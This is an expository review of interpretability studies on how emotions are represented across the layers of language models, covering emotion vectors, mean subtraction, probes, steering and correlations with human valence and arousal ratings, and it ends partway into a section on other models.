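# Emotion representations in the early layers of neural networks: do they group by affect, and why?

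## What the claim says and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers for every word, called activations, which researchers can record and compare. When the text is emotional, or when the prompt tells the model to write with a particular emotion, the activations group by emotion. In some models, the group for anger lies close to the one for disgust, and the group for sadness close to the one for fear. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported both pairs less than halfway through the layers of a small open model from Meta, and *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reported them in the final layer of four other models.

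One reading of the claim is that the network sorts emotions by affect, roughly as people do, and that it does so early in its processing. Another is that the grouping comes from word statistics. People write about anger and disgust in similar sentences with similar words, and a network that learns from those patterns might put the two together for that reason alone. Distinguishing these readings requires numerical definitions of "early", "close" and "independent of what the text is about", and these definitions vary across studies.

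### Tokens, layers and depth

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed vector, the static embedding. The static embedding of "cold" is the same in a sentence about coffee as in one about a marriage. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that has 256,000 different tokens and a vector of 4,608 numbers for each.

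The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it on, so every token position has a running total, the residual stream. A layer does this in two steps. If x is the residual stream at the start of the layer, and one leaves out the rescaling before each step, then

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network of its own, works on each position separately.

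Each layer only adds to the total, so information in the static embeddings stays there until some layer cancels it, and a similarity between two words' embeddings can still be visible many layers later. Only attention moves information between positions, so before the first layer runs, the vector at the last token of a text contains no information about the rest of the text. Zhang and Zhong trained small classifiers on that last token to choose among six emotions and neutral. Before the first layer, the classifiers scored 14 percent, which is chance. A quarter of the way through the network, they scored 64 percent in one model and 74 percent in another. The chance score applies only to the last token and doesn't show how much information about emotion the static embeddings of the other tokens hold together.

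Layer depth needs both a layer number and a fraction, because layer 12 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but about a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 27B, which has 46. Papers also differ on what counts as early. Hollowell uses the word for layers 0 to 11 of 46, roughly the first quarter. The pairs that Wang and colleagues reported appear by layer 12 of 28, or 43 percent, which is in the middle of the network on Hollowell's scale. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, uses "early" for an effect that reaches full strength anywhere between 9 and 38 percent, depending on the model. Layer numbering varies too, since layer 0 is the static embedding in Zhang and Zhong's work but the output of the first layer for Hollowell and for Wang and colleagues.

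The same fraction of depth can also mean different things in different models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) compared the main difference between emotions at each layer with human ratings of pleasantness. In Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, the match peaked by about 38 percent of depth and then largely vanished. In Apertus-8B, a fully open model, there was almost no match until about half depth. A claim that emotions become organized by pleasantness "early" would therefore be true of Gemma-4-E4B but not of Apertus-8B.

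### The measuring tools

Most of these studies start from an emotion vector, which is the average activation at one layer for one emotion minus the average for all the emotions in the study. If activations had only two numbers, and angry texts averaged (5, 2) while all emotions together averaged (4, 4), the anger vector would be (1, −2). *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built such vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. It averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onward. The stories for every emotion covered the same hundred topics, so the subtraction cancels most of what the stories share, such as grammar, narrative style and topic.

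Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adding up the products and dividing the sum by both vectors' lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987. All the activations in a layer share a large common part, and the measure can be almost uninformative if that part is not subtracted first. Keeman compared raw activations in one small Llama model and found an average similarity of 0.940 between texts with the same emotion and 0.938 between texts with different emotions.

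After the subtraction, the vectors sum to zero, so they cannot all be similar to one another. With six emotions and vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity over the 15 pairs is exactly −0.2 for any model. Two emotions are therefore "close" only relative to the others on the list, and a different list would give different similarities from the same activations.

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. The second accounts for the largest share of the remaining variance, and so on. In the vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first component accounts for about 26 percent of the variance and runs from fear and panic at one end to joy and optimism at the other.

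A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and takes the label from the total. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as a distance, reasoning that two emotions overlap if a probe often confuses them. Probes can be too sensitive when activations have many more coordinates than there are texts. Keeman's set of texts with emotion words has 80 items, and the smallest models in that study have 2,048 coordinates per activation, so some choice of weights will almost always separate the texts under any labels, even random ones. Only scores on texts outside the training set are therefore informative, and Keeman reports such scores.

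Representational similarity analysis compares two spaces by tabulating the similarities between all pairs of emotions in each space and correlating the two tables, so the spaces need not have any coordinates in common. With 171 emotions, each table has 14,535 pairs. Hollowell correlated the table of cosine similarities with a table of how far each pair of vectors responds to the same tokens in natural text, and got 0.907. Because the correlation is calculated over all the pairs, a few of them, including the pair of sadness and fear, could have quite different similarities in the two spaces without lowering it much.

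Researchers test whether an arrangement follows affect by comparing it with dimensions from psychology. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, with joy high and grief low. Arousal is how activated or calm it is, with panic high and gloom fairly low. Dominance is how much in control a person feels, which is more in anger than in fear. Emotions that are close on one dimension can be far apart on another. Fear is close to anger in valence and arousal, since both are unpleasant and agitated, but it is closer to sadness in dominance. Valence and arousal alone would suggest that fear sits next to anger, so the pairing of fear with sadness needs further explanation. None of these measures is evidence of whether a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results.

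### Three meanings of "independent of semantics"

Wang and colleagues describe their emotion vectors as independent of semantic content, meaning what the text is about. This can mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the representation is the same whatever the scenario, that it is still present when the text contains no emotion words, or that it carries more information than the average of the words in the text.

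Wang and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors are independent of the scenario, meaning that anger over a failed product launch and anger over a late train look much the same inside the model. But the prompts in that experiment named the emotion, with instructions such as "always reply in anger". The word "anger" was therefore present in every angry run, and a vector that registered only that word would be just as stable across scenarios.

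A probe might only be detecting emotion words, meaning words that name an emotion or state outright that someone feels it. To rule this out, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes without such words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photo and a small urn stand across from the woman's seat. A reader recognises grief at once. Keeman's probes could still tell eight emotions apart in these scenes, with a modest loss of accuracy, and Keeman concludes that the models are not merely spotting keywords. That seems right for keywords like "devastated" or "furious", but it is less clear for ordinary words that usually appear alongside one emotion, such as "urn", which turns up mostly in texts about death.

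A separate test is whether a representation captures more than those ordinary words. "She was relieved, not afraid" and "She was afraid, not relieved" contain the same words, so their averaged static embeddings are identical, and any difference between their activations in the model must come from the layers. As a baseline, Hollowell built emotion vectors from only the averaged static embeddings of the stories. None of the 300 stories checked named its own emotion, yet the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.960 before any layer had run, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. Stories about fear evidently share enough other vocabulary to bring the two vectors together. Sofroniew and colleagues write that a simple embedding model, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might uncover a similar structure.

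### Decodable, clustered and arranged by affect

An emotion is decodable at a layer if a probe can read it from the activations. Emotions are clustered if texts with the same emotion lie nearer to one another than to other texts. They are arranged by affect if related emotions lie near each other. The claim about anger and disgust is about arrangement, so an accurate probe or distinct clusters would not be enough to establish it.

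Keeman's results show that emotion can be decoded accurately from a model's representations even when they barely cluster by emotion. On texts with emotion words, probes in all six models scored at least 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeman then pooled these texts with the scenes that have no emotion words and computed a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and runs from −1 to 1. Grouped by emotion, the points scored between 0.04 and 0.09, which indicates very little clustering. In four of the six models, the texts grouped more by whether they contained emotion words than by which emotion they conveyed. Keeman calls this part of the work exploratory, since it rests on few texts. Probes can succeed despite weak clustering because a probe needs only one direction along which grief and rage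 differ consistently, while a silhouette score depends on all directions at once, most of which carry other information.

Vectors can also be clustered without the clusters having any arrangement, for example if there are six tight clusters at equal distances from one another. Hollowell's vectors are closer to the reverse, with stable neighbours but unstable borders between groups. The closest neighbour of "afraid" is "scared", and the closest neighbour of "joyful" is "happy". But when Hollowell sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups from 50 random starting points, about a third of the assignments changed from one start to another.

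Many statements about arrangement, including that of Wang and colleagues, come from two-dimensional plots, which are poor evidence about distance. The points (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) fall on the same spot in a plot of their first two coordinates, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. The first two principal components of Hollowell's emotion vectors together account for 40 percent of the variance, so a plot of those two omits the other 60 percent. Choi and Weber estimated how many dimensions the differences between 20 emotions spread over in Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, and got about 17 out of a possible 19. That estimate may be too high, though two dimensions would still leave out a lot. They used probe accuracy as a distance, and their probes averaged above 90 percent, which makes most pairs look about equally far apart, and points at equal distances need many dimensions.

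UMAP, a common method for drawing such maps, distorts the space to keep near neighbours together, and the gaps between its clusters have no fixed meaning. Hollowell includes a UMAP map but calls it illustrative only. Zhang and Zhong's maps show a classifier's seven output probabilities, reduced to two dimensions, rather than activations. Where anger and disgust overlap on these maps, the classifier has trouble telling them apart. Their activations may well be close together, but another language model labelled the texts, and the maps would show the same overlap if that model had confused the two emotions. A firmer test is to compute the similarities between emotion vectors in the full space and check whether disgust is still the nearest neighbour of anger.

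## An experiment that holds the scenario fixed and changes the emotion

Angry texts and sad texts usually describe different events, so a difference between the activations they produce may come from the events rather than the emotions. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by giving a model the same event six times and changing only the emotion it had to express in its reply. The user's message is identical in all six runs, so the topic is controlled more tightly than in the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues, which share only a list of topics.

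The event descriptions come from a dataset called SEV (Scenario–Event with Valence), which was written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of eight everyday domains, such as work, health and travel, the model wrote 20 neutral one-sentence scenarios in the first person. It then gave each scenario a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 descriptions. Wang and colleagues gave it an example to follow, in which someone hands in a weekly report and the manager praises it, notes the milestones or wants it redone. The instructions banned explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "sad", so any mood in the descriptions has to come from the events.

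Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Meta, on every description. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, read "Always reply in {emotion}" and limited the reply to two sentences. They filled the slot with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust, for 2,880 runs in all. Many of the combinations are odd, such as an angry reply to the news that a brainstorming session led to a successful product launch. But they ensure that every emotion is paired with the same good, neutral and bad news, so the outcomes cannot explain why the angry runs differ from the happy ones.

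GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the tone of each reply conveyed the requested emotion, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. About 98.9 percent of the replies passed. For the runs that produced those replies, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the last input token, just before the model generates its first word.

### From overlapping points to two pairs

In plots of these raw activations, the six points for an event lie on top of one another at layer 0, because all six runs end in the same token. The emotions begin to form separate groups at layer 9. By layer 12, anger lies close to disgust and sadness close to fear, while happiness and surprise are more isolated. This layout stays stable through the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues write that it fits human intuition about affect.

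"Shallow" is too strong a word for the pairing. Layer 9 of 28 is 32 percent of the way through the network, and layer 12, where the pairs appear, is 43 percent (or 46 percent if it is counted as the thirteenth layer to run, since the numbering starts at 0). Wang and colleagues can identify the emotion much earlier. After they subtract what the six runs for an event have in common, a linear probe identifies it at layer 0 with a perfect F1 score of 1.0. F1 combines how many of a probe's answers are right with how many cases it finds. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the first layer already puts anger beside disgust.

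The claim about the two pairs is a visual judgment from plots of one three-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues report no distances or cosine similarities between different emotions. Their large tables of cosines each compare one emotion with itself at different depths. The values are mostly above 0.90 in the later layers, which means that the direction for anger, for example, changes little there, but they don't show how close it is to the direction for disgust. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and printed the same kinds of plot, but they don't comment on which emotions lie close together in that model.

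### Subtracting the scenario

To separate the emotion from the event, Wang and colleagues follow four steps at each layer. Here, a(e, s) is the activation when the model reads event s with an instruction to reply in emotion e.

1. For each event, subtract the average over the six emotions: d(e, s) = a(e, s) − mean of a(·, s).
2. For each emotion, average d(e, s) over all events.
3. Subtract the average of the six results from each of them.
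4. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.

Step 3 can change the results only because about 33 of the 2,880 replies failed the check, leaving some events without all six runs. If every event had all six, the results of step 2 would already sum to zero.

A small example shows what the subtraction achieves. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and that there are three emotions and two events. The first event contributes (5, 2) and the second (1, 7). Anger adds (2, 0) to either of them, disgust adds (1, 1) and happiness adds (−3, −1). The model's activations are then:

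| | Anger | Disgust | Happiness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | (7, 2) | (6, 3) | (2, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Second event | (3, 7) | (2, 8) | (−2, 6) | (1, 7) |

The raw activations are a poor guide to which emotions are related. For the first event, anger has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with both disgust and happiness. Subtracting each row's average gives (2, 0) for anger, (1, 1) for disgust and (−3, −1) for happiness in both rows, so the event no longer affects the values. Anger now has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with disgust and −0.95 with happiness.

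The example works out neatly because it assumes additivity, meaning that each activation is the sum of an event part and an emotion part that is the same for every event. A real network doesn't have to satisfy this assumption. The residual stream is a sum, but each layer computes its contribution from everything already in the stream, so an instruction to be angry could have a different effect after good news than after bad news.

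If it did, the averaging in step 2 could produce a similarity that exists in no single event. Suppose anger adds (2, 0) and disgust adds (0, 2) in one event, these are swapped in another, and happiness adds (−2, −2) in both. Anger and disgust are at right angles in each event, so their cosine is 0. Averaged over the two events, both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1.

Some evidence suggests that this isn't what happened in Llama. Wang and colleagues also plot the activations after subtraction, and the points for each emotion form clusters that tighten with depth. If the offsets changed a lot from event to event, the points would scatter. But a plot can't show how much variation remains. Measuring the share of the variance that depends on the combination of event and emotion would test the assumption directly.

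### What the subtraction does to the cosines

Wang and colleagues treat the average over the six emotions as a neutral baseline. Four of the six are unpleasant, so the average is probably not neutral in tone. Subtracting it also removes anything all six share, such as sounding emotional, so the anger vector holds only what sets anger apart from the other five.

Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with brain scans. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) examines the practice of subtracting the average brain response before comparing responses to different conditions, such as faces and houses. The average is meant to capture what all the responses share, but each response is also part of the average, so subtracting it expresses every response relative to the others. With only two conditions,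 the results are always exact opposites. In the paper's simulation, the subtraction changed the correlation between the responses to faces and houses from 0.3 to −1.

The same thing happens in the example above if we remove happiness from the study. For the first event, the average of anger and disgust is (6.5, 2.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) for anger and (−0.5, 0.5) for disgust. Their cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to −1, even though the activations for anger and disgust have not changed.

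For longer lists the effect is weaker, and one can calculate it exactly. Take k vectors of length 1 that sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplied out, it consists of k ones (each vector with itself) and k(k − 1) cosines (each vector with every other, in both orders). If c is the average cosine, then

0 = k + k(k − 1)c, and so c = −1/(k − 1).

The −0.2 for six emotions comes from this formula, which also gives an average of −0.5 for three emotions and −0.006 for the 171 emotions of Sofroniew and colleagues. The formula is exact when the vectors have equal lengths before the final scaling. Otherwise, the average can be higher but never lower. In the worked example it is −0.38 instead of −0.5, because the happiness vector is much longer than the other two.

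If no two of the six emotions were more alike than any other two, every pair would have a cosine of −0.2. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) gives −1/(k − 1) as the lowest cosine that k equally spaced vectors can share, which is −0.2 for six. Image classifiers come close to this arrangement. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that, late in training, the average activations for the different classes approach equal lengths and equal angles after the overall average is subtracted.

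The cosines also have a fixed total, so if some pairs of emotions are closer together, others must be farther apart. Six vectors of equal length that sum to zero have 15 pairwise cosines, which add up to −3. If anger and disgust had a cosine of 0.7, and sadness and fear also had 0.7, the other 13 pairs would have to average −0.34. Some emotions would look isolated because of this arithmetic, regardless of how the model uses them.

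A study of the same Llama model shows how much the baseline matters. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) built vectors for 20 emotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral text instead of the average over the emotions. The average cosine similarity between the emotions was 0.44 when the model wrote emotional stories and 0.60 when it read emotional passages. Subtracting the average over the emotions would have forced the average similarity to about −0.05 if the resulting vectors had equal lengths. Opposites such as happy and sad did not have a negative cosine similarity in any of the models Jeong tested.

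In the worked example, suppose a neutral reply adds (−6, −6) to the event. Relative to this reply, anger is (8, 6) and happiness is (3, 5), and their cosine similarity is 0.93. It was −0.95 when measured from the average of the three emotions. Because the sign can change with the baseline, it is weak evidence of whether a model represents two emotions as opposites.

A comparison with the other pairs in the same study is more informative. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, Jeong found a cosine of 0.32 for happy and sad, against an average of 0.36 over all pairs. Happy and sad are therefore barely further apart than the average pair. In Mistral 7B, the cosine for loving and hostile was 0.18, against an average of 0.44, which suggests opposition, although Jeong picked out this pair as the best separated.

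Even such comparisons are not fully reliable, because the subtraction can change which of two pairs is closer. Garrido and colleagues warn that this is most likely when some conditions vary much more than others. They recommend leaving the subtraction out, but allow it when all the responses are extremely similar to begin with. Keeman's comparison of raw activations showed that this is the case in language models.

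Straight-line distance avoids the problem. Subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them, so in the worked example anger is 1.4 from disgust and 5.1 from happiness for any baseline and any list of emotions. This works only if the distances are measured before step 4, because scaling every vector to length 1 changes them.

None of this accounts for the pairing of anger with disgust and sadness with fear. Wang and colleagues saw both pairs in the raw activations, before any subtraction. And if happiness lies far from the other emotions, the subtraction pushes all four unpleasant emotions closer together, but that gives no reason for them to split into these pairs.

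### The emotion word in the system prompt

Word statistics could give such a reason. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues reject the idea that emotional expression in these models is "a surface artifact of lexical co-occurrence", meaning a by-product of which words tend to appear together. In their summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they go further and argue that because the input texts contain no emotion words, any differences in activations "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself".

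This inference does not hold, because the system prompt is also input. The six runs for an event differ only in the emotion named in that prompt, so subtracting their average removes everything that doesn't depend on the name. For anger, what remains may be an internal state that prepares an angry reply, a trace of the word "anger", or both.

At layer 0 the second possibility is close to certain. All six runs end in the same token, so any difference at that token after the first layer must have come through attention, and the only earlier text that differs is the emotion's name. At that stage the name's positions hold only static embeddings. The first layer can copy some of this to the last token, mix it with the rest and pass it through its MLP, but it has no other information about the emotion.

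So we should expect a perfect probe score at layer 0 from a model that has read the prompt. The raw points can still overlap in the plot because the copied trace is small compared with everything the six runs share, and it becomes visible only after the subtraction. If the layer-0 vectors for anger and disgust turned out to be close, the cause would have to be the embeddings of those two words and what one layer does to them.

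One could run the same experiment with the instruction "Always reply in Spanish" and its equivalents for Portuguese, Finnish and three other languages. This would yield six directions that a probe could tell apart at layer 0 and that stayed the same whatever the event. The Spanish direction would quite possibly lie near the Portuguese one. The directions would be real and useful for predicting what the model does next, but they wouldn't show whether the model had only registered the name of the language or had already begun to compose in it.

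Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, makes this objection to a group of studies and cites the prompts of Wang and colleagues as one example. Keeman grants that the models in these studies may represent the emotion itself, but points out that a representation of the emotion word would be enough to produce the results. Wang and colleagues kept emotion words out of their event descriptions, so the objection applies only to their system prompt. They used instructions because earlier studies had measured how models recognise emotion in a text, and they wanted to find out how a model produces it.

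The objection gets weaker with depth. Any representation of the requested emotion has to start from the one word that names it, because nothing else in the input specifies the emotion. A person told to act angry also starts from a word. By layer 9 the emotions form separate groups in the raw activations, so the part that depends on the emotion has grown from a difference too small to see into one of the main differences between runs. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last input token, so preparation for an angry answer should be present there by the later layers. Keeman's results with scenes that contain no emotion words also count against the crudest version of the objection.

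But the pairing appears at 43 percent of depth, where the model could be carrying both a trace of the word and the preparation of a reply. Varying the wording would help to separate them. One could ask for "rage" or "irritation" instead of "anger", or tell the model to reply like someone whose car has just been towed, and check whether the vectors still agree and whether disgust is still the nearest neighbour. Another control would be to include the word without any instruction to express it, for instance in a sentence about a film called "Anger". If the vector responded just as strongly to the film title, it would be registering the word.

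### Steering as a reply to these objections

Wang and colleagues offer evidence that their vectors are more than a product of the dataset. They had GPT-4o-mini write a second set of 480 descriptions, deleted the emotion instruction from the system prompt, and added the vectors to the activations in layers 11 to 20. About 91 percent of the replies then expressed the intended emotion. They take this as support for treating the six-emotion average as neutral.

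In Llama, at least, the directions carry over to new scenarios, which would be unlikely if the vectors had picked up peculiarities of the original events. In Qwen, the same method worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for the four unpleasant emotions, a failure that Wang and colleagues attribute to safety training. The Llama result also shows that the model's later layers respond to these directions, which a probe alone cannot show.

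It does not settle what the vectors represent. If the anger vector were a trace of the word "anger" in the prompt, adding it to a run without the instruction would restore part of what the researchers had deleted, and the model would plausibly reply angrily. Keeman makes the general point that ambiguity in the texts used to build the vectors carries over to steering.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the baseline is neutral. Jeong steered several models, including the same Llama model, with vectors measured against a baseline of neutral text, and an independent emotion classifier found the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons across the models. Two sets of vectors measured from different baselines can both push a model towards the intended emotion, even when the cosines between emotions differ greatly from one set to the other, so steering success doesn't show which set of cosines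 describes the arrangement correctly.

Wang and colleagues' scoring method limits what the replies can show about the pairs. They gave GPT-4o-mini each reply with its target emotion and asked only whether the tone matched. A reply that sounded as disgusted as it did angry could count as a match for either emotion, and the score would not record the overlap. If the rater had chosen among the six emotions without knowing the target, its errors would have shown which emotions the steered replies resembled. Frequent confusion of anger with disgust, and of sadness with fear, would have been evidence for the two pairs that doesn't depend on a plot.

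## Measurements layer by layer: where the arrangement appears

Wang and colleagues judged their two pairs by eye, in one small model. Other researchers have since measured how emotions are arranged at many layers, in several models and with far longer lists of emotions. Most of these measurements concern valence and arousal rather than particular pairs, so they show at which layers emotions begin to line up by affect but seldom where disgust lies relative to anger.

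### The 171-emotion method

The most widely copied method is the one Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used for their 171 emotion vectors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied, write 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and a topic, 205,200 in all. They then averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then.

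The vectors sometimes responded to things that have nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers added a cleaning step. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, calculated the principal components of those activations, and kept as many as they needed to account for half of the variance. Neutral texts presumably differ in such things as length, formatting and word frequency. If p₁, p₂ and so on are these components, each of length 1, the cleaned version of an emotion vector v is

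v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

If the anger vector were (3, 4) and neutral texts varied only in the second coordinate, the cleaned vector would be (3, 0). Cleaning could also discard information about emotion if some of it lay along a neutral component. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without the cleaning. Hollowell found that cleaning removes 18 percent of the variance in the vectors in Gemma 2 27B.

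About two thirds of the way through Claude's layers, emotions that people would call similar have similar vectors. Fear is close to anxiety, sadness to grief, and joy to excitement. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. One cluster contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration.

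Fear and sadness therefore fall into different clusters in Claude. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' plots, which pair the two, because on a list of six emotions sadness has to be closest to one of five others, while the list of 171 also includes grief and melancholy. Hollowell compared the members of Claude's anger cluster with those of his own clusters and reports that it also contains words for contempt. Contempt is related to disgust, so this mildly supports the other pair, anger and disgust.

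Sofroniew and colleagues compared the arrangement with human affect ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. An emotion's position on the first principal component correlates with its rated valence at 0.81, and its position on the second correlates with its rated arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that valence accounts for about 66 percent of the variation along the first component, and arousal for about 44 percent along the second. Arousal is split between the second and third components in proportions that vary by layer.

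Those results come from a single layer. To see whether the arrangement changes with depth, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions at 14 evenly spaced layers, then compared the results across layers. The results are similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers the model has, so nobody outside the company can convert "early-middle" into a layer number. The 14 layers also come from the central part of the network, so the comparison excludes the very beginning.

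The vectors can also respond to different things at different depths even when their arrangement is stable. In 16 test texts, two people feel different emotions and a later sentence refers to both again. Where "her" refers back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector responds weakly in early layers and more strongly in later ones. Changing a drug dose or adding a "not" also affects the responses mainly in later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional tone of the current words, regardless of context. If so, the arrangement in those layers could largely reflect the words' connotations.

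### All 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so Hollowell could examine every layer. He repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories, again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. He used the base model, which Google trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. He gave it the stories as plain text, without an instruction to express an emotion, so Keeman's objection to prompts that name the emotion doesn't apply.

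At layer 31, two thirds of the way through, the results resemble Claude's. The first component correlates with human valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. These figures are imprecise because only 45 emotions were rated. The 95 percent interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. The clusters again separate fear from low mood, but contempt moves from the anger cluster to one with words for vigilance.

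Hollowell then compared the table of similarities at every layer with the one at layer 31. A score of 1 would mean that the two tables are identical up to scale. The average score is 0.89 in layers 0 to 11, 0.90 in layers 12 to 21, 0.98 in layers 22 to 26, and 0.999 in layers 27 to 34. It falls to 0.95 in the last five layers, where the activations also shrink abruptly.

A score of 0.89 still leaves room for many differences. Of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours at layer 31, only about seven are among its ten nearest in layers 0 to 11, compared with nearly all ten in layers 27 to 34. The first half of the network adds little to the score, since the averaged static embeddings score 0.88 before any layer has run.

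The match with human valence follows the same course. It averages 0.47 in layers 0 to 11, 0.48 in layers 12 to 21, 0.69 across the change and 0.74 after it. So the early arrangement is related to pleasantness, but much less than the later one. At layer 10 the first component carries 43 percent of the variance, more than at any other layer, but valence explains only about a fifth to a third of the variation along it. The largest difference between emotions in the early layers is therefore mostly something other than pleasantness.

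Arousal appears later still. Hollowell fixed the direction of the second component in advance, with words like "furious" at its positive end and words like "calm" at its negative end. The component's correlation with human arousal ratings is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.38 at layer 25. It is reliably positive only from layer 27 (59 percent of depth) onward, and peaks at 0.74 at layer 38. Even at layer 31, arousal no longer lined up with the second component when Hollowell recalculated the components from the 45 rated emotions alone. For these reasons, he does not count arousal as replicated.

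Wang and colleagues' pairs emerged at 43 percent of depth, and the layout then stayed the same to the end. In this model, that depth would be around layer 20, shortly before the arrangement changes and the neighbours of anger and sadness shift again. This difference is hard to interpret because depth doesn't translate simply from one model to another, even within the Gemma 2 family.

### Six models from one family

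*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The study used the same stories for all six models.

Two thirds of the way through the layers, the six models' arrangements are nearly the same. The tables of similarities agree at 0.992 or better between models, only slightly below the 0.998 that Hollowell got by resampling the stories for a single model. The first component correlates with human valence at 0.71 to 0.78 in every model. The arousal correlation is weaker, from 0.36 to 0.67. Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.06 on average and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.08. Both changes are smaller than 0.15, which Hollowell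 had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would count. But they went in the same direction at all three model sizes, so tuning may well have a small effect.

The first component, which tracks valence, explains 31.6 percent of the variance in the smallest base model and 26.7 percent in the largest, so a plot of the leading components leaves out more of the variance in a larger model.

Hollowell also tested whether the models arrange emotions alike by fitting one rotation and one rescaling that map the 2B model's vectors onto the 27B model's. He fitted them on four fifths of the emotions and used them to predict the larger model's vectors for the rest. Every predicted vector was closest to the larger model's actual vector for the same emotion. Such close agreement doesn't require any understanding of affect. In a variant of the test where the two sets of vectors came from stories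 on different topics, simple word counts did as well as the models' vectors, matching about 88 percent of the emotions correctly.

The arrangement settles at very different depths in different models. Hollowell looked for the first layer where the table of similarities agrees with the one at two thirds of depth at 0.97 or better and continues to do so for three layers. This is layer 7 of 26 in the 2B models (27 percent of depth), layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9B models (21 or 24 percent), and layer 23 of 46 in the 27B models (50 percent). Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model's predictions and trained the 27B models from scratch.

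A related measurement is whether an emotion's name can be read from its vector. A model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an emotion vector from any layer and see which tokens score highest. Hollowell did this for the 140 emotions whose name is a single token and ranked each name among all 256,000 tokens. Chance would give a median rank near 128,000, and he called the names readable once the median was below 10,000.

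In the 2B and 9B models, the names are readable from layer 0, with median ranks between 3,700 and 5,100. In the base 27B model, the median rank starts at 127,700, falls to about 25,500 by layer 21, and drops to about 6,300 at layer 23, where the arrangement also settles. This match depends on the rank threshold, because the names don't reach the top 1,000 until layer 29 or the top 100 until layer 34. Random directions score near chance in all six models, so the early readability in the 2B and 9B models is a property of the emotion vectors. In the tuned 2B model, however, this early readability disappears without the cleaning step.

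The stories avoid naming their emotions, so a readable name means that the model's average response to stories about guilt, for example, points towards the word "guilty". This method is a poor test of whether emotion is present at all, because its results are at chance at layer 0 even though the 27B models' static embeddings already show a moderate match with human valence.

### Earlier and later appearances in other models

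Van der Ben and colleagues found the contrast between Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B using the same 171 emotions. They had each model write a set of stories and then ran both models on both sets, which separates the effect of the model from that of the text.

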